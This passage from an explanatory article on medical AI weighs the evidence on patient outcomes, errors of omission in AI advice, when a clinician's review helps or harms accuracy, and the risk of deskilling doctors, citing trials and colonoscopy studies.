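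Hospitals often measure processes because they are easier to count than outcomes, and hope that outcomes will improve as a result. Ranji says decades of work on quality have shown that some processes are strongly linked to better outcomes, while hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. Nearly every result in AI's favour, from AMIE's lists of diagnoses to MIRA's orders, is about a process.

A correct diagnosis may not change the outcome if the patient has a virus that will clear up by itself, and a good prescription doesn't help someone who can't afford the drug. Scores for quality of care can also rise when care hasn't improved, as when a tool that reads a clinician's notes improves only the notes.

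Even when a process of care affects outcomes, the effect can be small. Suppose AI raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 85%, and a correct decision prevents a treatment failure in 3% of patients, because most patients would recover, or fail to recover, whatever the clinician did. Among 1,000 patients, AI would then produce 150 more correct decisions and prevent four or five failures. That is roughly the adjusted estimate from the Kenya trial, which was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

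Ranji therefore goes too far when he writes that AI "did not affect" treatment failure. The trial didn't show a benefit, but it didn't rule out a modest one, which would matter across millions of visits. He is still right that a health system that wants to replace clinicians needs to know what happens to the patients, and a 15-point lead in correct decisions doesn't show that.

Evidence on whether medical AI improves patient outcomes is scarce. Dose of AI's *The proof problem* describes an April 2026 article by researchers Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who concluded that in many cases nobody knows whether it does. They blame funding that goes to building new models instead of testing existing ones on patients. Breast screening is a partial exception because the MASAI trial counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. However, the software it tested reads mammograms and can't conduct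 a consultation.

### What AI leaves out

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025; results updated 2026) examined the harm AI advice could do. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated the balance of benefit and harm for every step a doctor might plausibly take. An answer could err by recommending a harmful step or omitting a necessary one. The researchers called an error severe only if all three raters did.

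In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an immune therapy but wanted to continue it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and calling in her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction, partly because she wanted to continue. Wu and colleagues give Gemini's response as an example of a weaker answer.

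One study tested 20 well-known language models and four AI tools that search the medical literature for clinicians. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These are dangerous in practice because a doctor may notice a wrong drug on a list, but nothing on the list would alert them to a missing test.

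Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. Wu and colleagues also gave cases to 101 American generalist physicians, who scored lower than many of the AI systems. The physicians did better with AI's help but still scored lower than the leading models. The results are a reason not to treat AI's advice as complete, but they are not evidence that an unaided generalist would be safer.

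The percentages also come from selected cases and assume that someone follows the advice to the letter and does nothing more, so they don't mean that a quarter of patients would come to harm. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. More worryingly, every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should have made no difference.

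The ranking of systems also depends on the test. The tools built for clinicians beat the general models on Wu and colleagues' cases, but Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, discusses a *Nature Medicine* paper that found the opposite on other popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, whose tool did badly in that paper, objected that general models had already been exposed to some of the questions and answers.

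A test can also make AI look worse than it is. Kucharski describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for the public, underestimated the seriousness of 52% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the researchers had made the model choose an answer without letting it ask questions, and that about 85% of the errors came from a single scenario. When OpenAI repeated the test and let the model respond freely, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the cases concerned. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but a group at Macquarie University made a similar argument. However, a model that asks for more information has not necessarily recognised the emergency, and the patient might not reply.

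Other tests measure how well AI revises a diagnosis when given new information. In a script concordance test, the examiner describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis and then adds a fact. The woman with chest pain might first seem to have a clot in her lung, then mention that she fell against a table yesterday. The AI then has to judge how much less likely a clot has become. There is no single right answer, so the score depends on how a panel of experts answered.

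McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions in a benchmark called SCT-Bench. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* warns that a system with nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may still do poorly on SCT-Bench. This weakness would matter most in an emergency department, where facts arrive one at a time and often conflict.

### What a test of medical superintelligence would need

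Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. Tu's AMIE ran on PaLM 2, and the Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues tested much newer models in the spring of 2026, and omissions were still the main problem. An old model's failure isn't necessarily a permanent limit, but a better model doesn't guarantee a better result in a clinic, as AMIE's move from tests with actors to tests with patients suggests.

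A test of medical superintelligence would have to cover much more than diagnosis. PhysicianBench, a benchmark listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, has 100 long tasks in a record system. Each takes an average of 27 actions, and the examiners check whether the AI found the right information, reasoned well, carried out the orders and documented them. Other benchmarks cover writing X-ray reports and answering patients' questions.

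The comparison group would also have to be stronger. These studies mostly compared AI with primary care doctors and other generalists, who sometimes had to work by text chat or without their usual references. Outperforming them matters for patients who would otherwise see a generalist, but it doesn't show that AI would outperform a leading cardiologist working on a difficult heart problem with her colleagues and usual tools.

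Expert opinion can't be the only standard either. On a script concordance test, or any other test that scores answers against specialists' ratings, an AI that judged the evidence better than the specialists would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Researchers can use such tests to show that AI has reached the experts' level, but to show that it has surpassed them, they need a result that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as whether the patient lived.

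That means trials in patients, and Ranji wants them to measure clinical outcomes, patients' experience, safety and unintended consequences. Testing the claim that AI should decide alone would require some of the patients to receive care from AI without a clinician. No patients received such care in the Boston study or the Kenyan trial.

Such trials would have to be large. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 21,600 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5%, more than twice as many as the Kenyan researchers analysed. It would need even more if researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients, as they did in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, took over 100,000 patients. A trial that measured blood pressure or blood sugar could be far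 smaller, because every patient has a reading and a change shows within months. But a good result would show only that the AI can manage blood pressure or blood sugar.

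## Whether a clinician's review improves the AI's answer

Wachter expects doctors working with AI to give the best care, while Emanuel and colleagues expect doctors to worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. Either could be right about a particular task, depending on how many of the AI's errors the doctor corrects and how many of its right answers she overrules.

### The break-even point

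Let *a* again be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. After her review, the share of right answers is:

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part represents the right answers she leaves alone, and the second represents the errors she corrects. Review helps only when *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one.

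In an example with invented numbers, a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and overrules 3% of its right answers. If the AI is 90% accurate, her review raises accuracy to 92.3%, but if it is 99% accurate, her review lowers accuracy to about 96.5%. Her ratio of *c* to *w* is about 17, so she helps only when the AI gives fewer than about 17 right answers for each wrong one, that is, when its accuracy is below about 94.3%. The first AI gives 9 and the second gives 99. To improve the second AI's accuracy while correcting only half its errors, she would have to overrule fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

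In the formula, *c* and *w* are fixed, but both probably change as AI improves. Wu and colleagues warn that doctors may miss more errors when a system is usually right, which would lower *c*. But a doctor who trusts the system more should also overrule fewer right answers, which would lower *w*. We can't tell from the formula which would fall faster.

Review can also help some groups of patients even when the AI's average accuracy is high. Suppose the 99% system makes 10,000 decisions, and 60 of its 100 errors concern 300 unusual patients. It is only 80% accurate for those patients, well below the doctor's break-even point. If she reviewed only them, she would correct 30 errors and introduce about 7, so the total would fall from 100 to about 77. If she reviewed everyone, the total would rise to 347. Emanuel and colleagues' argument requires AI to be *consistently* better, and this system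 isn't. However, someone would have to identify the 300 patients, and Wu and colleagues say that models can't reliably indicate when their answers are uncertain.

### When some errors do more harm

Review can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors. In the first calculation about the woman with chest pain, missing a heart attack did 49 times as much harm as a needless overnight admission. Suppose all 100 of the AI's errors are missed heart attacks, and the doctor's only mistakes are needless admissions. The doctor's review then prevents 50 missed heart attacks and adds 297 needless admissions. If a needless admission counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls from 4,900 units to 2,747, although the number of errors rises from 100 to 347.

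With these rates, a doctor's review of the 99% system reduces harm if the average error she corrects is at least six times as harmful as the average error she introduces. That will often be true if she is more cautious than the AI. But if she is rushing to free beds and sends home patients the AI correctly recommended keeping, her review adds the most harmful kind of error. A hospital therefore needs to know how many mistakes its doctors make when they overrule the AI, and which kinds.

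### Trials of doctors with and without AI

Three studies compared doctors without AI, doctors with AI, and AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All could use their normal references, and a random half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was a similar trial with 92 physicians and five cases about what to do next for a patient. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 physicians and a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

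| Study | Measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, management | Average score for management decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff | Right diagnosis among the first ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI alone scored highest in all three studies, but its lead over the doctors who used it varied greatly. In the diagnosis trial, access to AI closed only about a ninth of the gap between doctors without AI and AI alone. It closed half the gap in McDuff and colleagues' study and about nine tenths in the management trial, where the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance.

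The diagnosis trial, which supporters of autonomous AI often cite because its gap is so wide, didn't test whether doctors make the AI's answers worse by reviewing them. The doctors had a chatbot and could ask it whatever they liked, while the researchers gave the AI working alone the full case and a prompt they had refined beforehand. The doctors never saw the answers that scored 92%, so they couldn't have made them worse. The trial does show that giving doctors a chatbot may not help them much.

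The 92% also came from only three runs through the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the AI scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. Examiners gave marks for the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, so a doctor could name the right disease and still lose marks for a brief explanation. Goh and colleagues wrote that their results don't support using AI for diagnosis without a physician's oversight, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts.

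The management trial had a similar weakness. Examiners gave points for reasonable steps and took none away for wrong ones, so longer answers could score higher. Doctors with AI did better than those without it, but they also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists possible reasons why doctors in the diagnosis trial gained so little, but notes that the trial tested none of them: the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Everett and colleagues followed up the first possibility in *From Tool to Teammate*, using a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working with a doctor on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with this tool did better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but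 they weren't clearly better than AI alone. The better tool apparently helped doctors use the AI's knowledge, but this trial didn't show that they added to it.

According to *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* suggests that physicians' input can improve AI models' diagnoses of complex cases, although the study had a limited number of cases.

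Physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, but they also scored below the leading models even with AI's help. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The scores weighted errors by how much harm they could do, so accounting for severity didn't reverse the result.

The physicians who used AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left its valuable advice out of their plans. If they had included that advice, their plans would have been better than both the ones they wrote and the AI's. This suggests that the physicians had thought of useful steps the AI missed. But the researchers used experts' ratings to identify the valuable advice, and a doctor in a clinic would have to identify it without them.

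### Doctors who saw the AI's answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to testing clinicians' review of AI answers. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own.

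The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. But the study's counts imply that the AI's answers were right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer.

The same counts give real values for the break-even formula. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with a wrong answer in 67 of them, so *w* was about 10%. The AI was wrong in the other 92, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31, so *c* was about 34%. The ratio of *c* to *w* was about 3, while the AI gave 7 right answers for each wrong one. At these rates, the physicians would have improved only a system less than about 76% accurate.

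Reviewing a better AI's answers would have been a harder test for the clinicians. The AI they used ran on Llama 4 Scout. On a larger set of similar questions, a version that ran on GPT-5 was 93% accurate, or about 13 right answers for each wrong one.

These values probably don't apply to a clinic. Everything the physicians needed was in the written question, so they couldn't catch an error by noticing something about the patient that the AI didn't know. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to change their own. A doctor who starts from the AI's answer might overrule it less often but also catch fewer of its errors.

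### What the meta-analyses pooled

Emanuel and colleagues rely on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread of scores.

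On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a specialist might improve an AI's answers on a task where a generalist would make them worse.

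The analysis supports Emanuel and colleagues' claim about human review on average, but the results varied widely. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics, while others tested students or people paid to do small tasks online. Combining people and AI did more harm in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as deciding whether a review was fake, than in tasks where they created something. Choosing a diagnosis from a list resembles the first kind of task, but writing a plan for a patient with several illnesses involves both choosing and creating.

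The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of the AI was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The earlier pattern therefore also holds for generative AI, at least on average.

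This later analysis covers all kinds of work, not just medicine. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which may be the most useful finding for medicine. The researchers can't yet say whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

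The 2025 review of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which Emanuel and colleagues also cite, is more directly relevant because it covers only health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. The review predates the models that hospitals can buy now.

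Emanuel and colleagues quote the review's conclusion that teams did no better than AI alone. This is weaker than their claim that a doctor's review is likely to make AI worse. If a team is about as accurate as the AI, the doctor's review doesn't improve accuracy, but a hospital could still keep her for other reasons without harming patients.

Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from human-AI teams, but researchers defined effectiveness in different ways and usually measured short-term performance on a task. A doctor can do better with AI than without it, as the dermatology physicians did, and still do worse than the AI alone.

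All these averages may also underestimate what people could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 decisions and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included experiments in which participants saw the right answer after each decision, so most participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

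When people got this feedback, the combination scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two, compared with 0.17 below without it. The evidence is tentative, since neither figure was clearly different from zero and none of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback. But it is a good reason not to treat the average as a fixed limit on what doctors could do with practice.

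### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgement. Emanuel and colleagues report that about three quarters of studies of algorithm aversion found it, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This aversion raises *w* in the break-even formula.

Physicians who reject good AI advice can leave their own errors uncorrected, as the dermatology study shows. In 171 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The physician's final answer was still wrong in 61 of them, more than a third.

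The physicians who rejected correct advice seem to have been weighing the evidence, and weren't necessarily averse to machines. They accepted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one of the AI's sources supported its answer, but only 34% of the time when they thought none did. A doctor would be sensible to treat a colleague's advice the same way. The Kenyan clinical officers, who fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts, may also have had practical reasons, such as a long queue or a test the patient couldn't afford.

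If doctors dislike taking advice from software, showing them its track record might help, but if they reject good answers because the sources look weak, the developer needs to provide better sources.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias lowers *c*, because the doctor accepts answers that she should have corrected. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. They gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, and deliberately made some of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

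Experience therefore gave some protection, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The falls in accuracy combine two effects, because a radiologist given a wrong suggestion doesn't get the help of a right one and may also be misled.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below a baseline without AI, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used a modern language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

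The problem predates language models and has affected real patients. Electrocardiograph machines have long printed an automated reading of the heart's rhythm. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease, cites a study of patients in whom the machine had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases they gave unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

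But the clinicians in that study rejected about three quarters of the wrong readings, while the dermatology physicians corrected a third of the wrong answers. One likely reason is that a doctor can check the rhythm on the tracing herself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify. Review should therefore work better for a heart tracing than for a prediction drawn from hundreds of entries in a patient's record.

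Giving reasons or sources doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the sources that persuade physicians to accept good advice can also persuade them to accept bad advice. When the dermatology physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 2 of 25 decisions if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, and in 15 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

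Automation bias can make a clinician's review useless, but unlike algorithm aversion, it can't by itself make the result worse than AI alone. A doctor who accepted every answer would leave the AI's accuracy unchanged, because both *c* and *w* would be zero. On tasks with one right answer, review makes the result worse only when people overrule or ignore good answers more often than they correct bad ones.

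However, automation bias can harm patients if a hospital relies on doctors' review to make a mediocre system safe. Suppose the hospital buys a system that is 90% accurate and expects doctors to correct half of its errors. If they correct almost none, about one patient in ten gets a wrong answer instead of one in twenty. Some of those patients would have been better off with a doctor who had no AI.

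Telling doctors to trust AI more would probably lower *w*, but it would also lower *c*. Telling them to be more sceptical would raise both. Training or a better display would help only if it made doctors better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The comparison with chess

Emanuel and colleagues use chess as an example of what may happen in medicine. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by their account a person playing without help last beat a computer in 2005. By 2017, computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers.

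This history partly fits both sides' predictions. Human partners eventually stopped improving the computers' play, as Emanuel and colleagues expect to happen with AI in medicine. But the best teams apparently remained competitive for years after computers overtook the best players, roughly as Wachter expects of doctors with AI. The comparison can't show how long such a period would last in medicine, or whether it is already ending for some tasks.

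Chess also has an agreed way to score a game, so people could establish that computers were better by counting wins. In medicine, members of a panel can disagree about whether a frail man should have an operation, and he may disagree with them too. The break-even formula therefore applies only to narrower questions, such as whether his heart tracing shows atrial fibrillation.

The best reason to expect doctors to remain useful after AI surpasses them at reasoning is that they may know things about a patient that the AI doesn't. A doctor may know that a woman with chest pain looks much worse than she did an hour ago, or that she has been playing down her symptoms. A human working with a chess computer has no such advantage, because both see the whole board. The doctor's advantage will shrink if AI gets access to cameras, monitors and patients' own accounts, and it is already small when a doctor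 reviews a case from the same written record that the AI used.

A chess player also learns the result within hours and can go back over the game to find the mistake. Doctors often learn the outcome late or not at all. If a doctor overrules the AI and sends home a patient who has a heart attack a week later, the patient may go to another hospital. The doctor could then repeat the mistake for years while believing that her judgement was better than the AI's. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable, so doctors may find it harder than chess players did to learn when to overrule a computer.

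Late feedback is also a problem for anyone who wants to let the AI decide alone. If the hospital doesn't find out what happened to the patient, it can't tell whether the doctor or the AI was right, so it can't work out *a*, *c* or *w*.

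## Whether clinicians can keep the skill to disagree

A doctor can correct an AI's errors only if she can recognise them. In the earlier example, the AI was 90% accurate, and a doctor who corrected half its errors and overruled 3% of its right answers raised the accuracy to 92.3%. If she lost enough skill that she corrected only a fifth of its errors, her review would lower the accuracy from 90% to 89.3%.

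Relying on AI may erode a doctor's skills, because she gets less practice at the work she leaves to software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates three risks, using terms it credits to Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol. Deskilling is losing an ability one had. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because AI does the work one would have learned it from. Mis-skilling is picking up bad habits from AI's errors. A cardiologist who stops reading heart tracings closely may lose the ability to do so. A student who has always seen the AI's reading first may never develop that ability, and may learn to label a harmless rhythm dangerous if the AI often does.

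Practice may restore a deskilled doctor's skills, but a doctor who never learned them has none to restore. Mis-skilling may be the hardest to notice, because a doctor who has learned to make the AI's mistakes will agree with it when it makes them. Some evidence suggests that people who have worked with a biased system keep making its errors when they work alone. Experience doesn't fully protect a doctor, since a surgeon with thirty years' practice may know little about a rare skin disease and learn about it mainly from AI.

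### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies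 from about three months before installation with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

Before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall occurred at all four centres, and in comments carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said its size and consistency pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

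The study is observational because nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI or carry on without it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. Comparing the trial's days with and without AI could show how AI affected colonoscopies on those days, but not how months of using it affected the doctors.

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Patients in the second period were slightly younger,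 which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced.

Results from the days when the doctors used AI are another reason for doubt. They found an adenoma in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, also below their earlier rate of 28.4% without AI. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, this drop suggests that the doctors were busier or that their patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. If so, earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors who had already come to rely on it. Both explanations fit the figures, and the drop could also be due to chance.

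*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the number fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, in line with the detection rate, so this is weak evidence against deskilling. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed, which is more reassuring, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a sizeable change.

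The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the five women accounted for about two thirds of the lost detections. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility about the two centres that started with the highest rates.

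Even a real fall might not mean that the doctors had lost a skill. Osmani doubted that three months could undo 27 years of experience, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them. A doctor who is used to waiting for AI to draw a box around each growth may search less carefully when she works without it, even if she could still find the growth by looking. Her patients are worse off either way, but a habit is probably easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

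### Later results from Norway and Japan

Two later studies didn't find the same fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. This is a cruder measure than the adenoma detection rate because the doctor judges the size by eye. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

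| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After statistical adjustment, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after using AI than before, and the experienced doctors' rates hardly moved. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

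The results may differ because the Polish researchers tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian researchers tested doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit. Even so, doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI running would be in the same position as the Polish doctors. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it.

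*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. This is closer to the Polish situation because AI stayed in use, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

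Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven. These studies also test only whether doctors can spot growths on a screen, so they can't show whether a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis every day gets worse at diagnosis.

### Trainees who start with AI

In *AI made me a better doctor. It's made medicine students worse*, the physician Rachael Bedard writes that AI improves her own work but that she worries about her students and residents, who, unlike her, are learning medicine with AI already available.

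Ke and colleagues examined never-skilling in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, summarises their paper and cautions that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. Researchers have mostly measured how trainees perform with AI assistance. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that trainees detect more adenomas with AI. It calls their later performance without AI the priority for future research.

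AI can also teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, learners practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. In a final test without the guidance, they beat a control group on six key measures. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, which pooled 12 randomised trials of training in simulations, found that AI improved on traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures but made no significant difference for assessing and diagnosing patients.

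Those results are encouraging for manual skills, but they are weaker evidence about clinical judgement. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a pilot study of 44 students, a chatbot built around the course helped students prepare for discussions but made no significant difference to what they remembered later.

The clearest evidence that AI can stop people learning comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in secondary-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues.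 Pupils with unrestricted AI did better than a control group while practising, but worse once they had to work alone. A version of the AI built to tutor them largely removed the harm.

A coding exercise is very different from years of hospital training, where a senior doctor questions the trainee's reasoning, but the pattern is consistent with the medical results. Learners seem to do well if they still have to do the work themselves when using AI, and badly if AI does it for them, so a hospital can't judge AI's effect on its trainees just by knowing whether they use it.

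### When a skill can safely lapse

Doctors have given up skills before without obvious harm to patients. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System. He used to worry that younger colleagues trained in laparoscopy (surgery using a camera and instruments passed through small cuts) wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

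In Chehade's example, open surgery was a fallback, and better tools made it less necessary. A hospital still needs somebody who can do it, because the tools can handle "many" complications but not all, but not every surgeon has to be able to. Laparoscopic surgeons also don't need open surgery to notice their mistakes, because they still do the operation themselves and can see the bleeding on the screen.

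The example doesn't apply to skills that clinicians use to check AI. Clinicians probably caught most of the wrong automated heart readings because they could read a tracing themselves. If they lost that ability, nobody at the bedside would notice the machine's mistakes.

Wachter and the London gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad disagree along these lines in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. Wachter points out that doctors have lost many old skills without harm, such as examining the heart and lungs without a stethoscope. Ahmad, who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, answers that people need to supervise AI for as long as it is in use because it can get worse as the world around it changes, a problem the stethoscope doesn't have.

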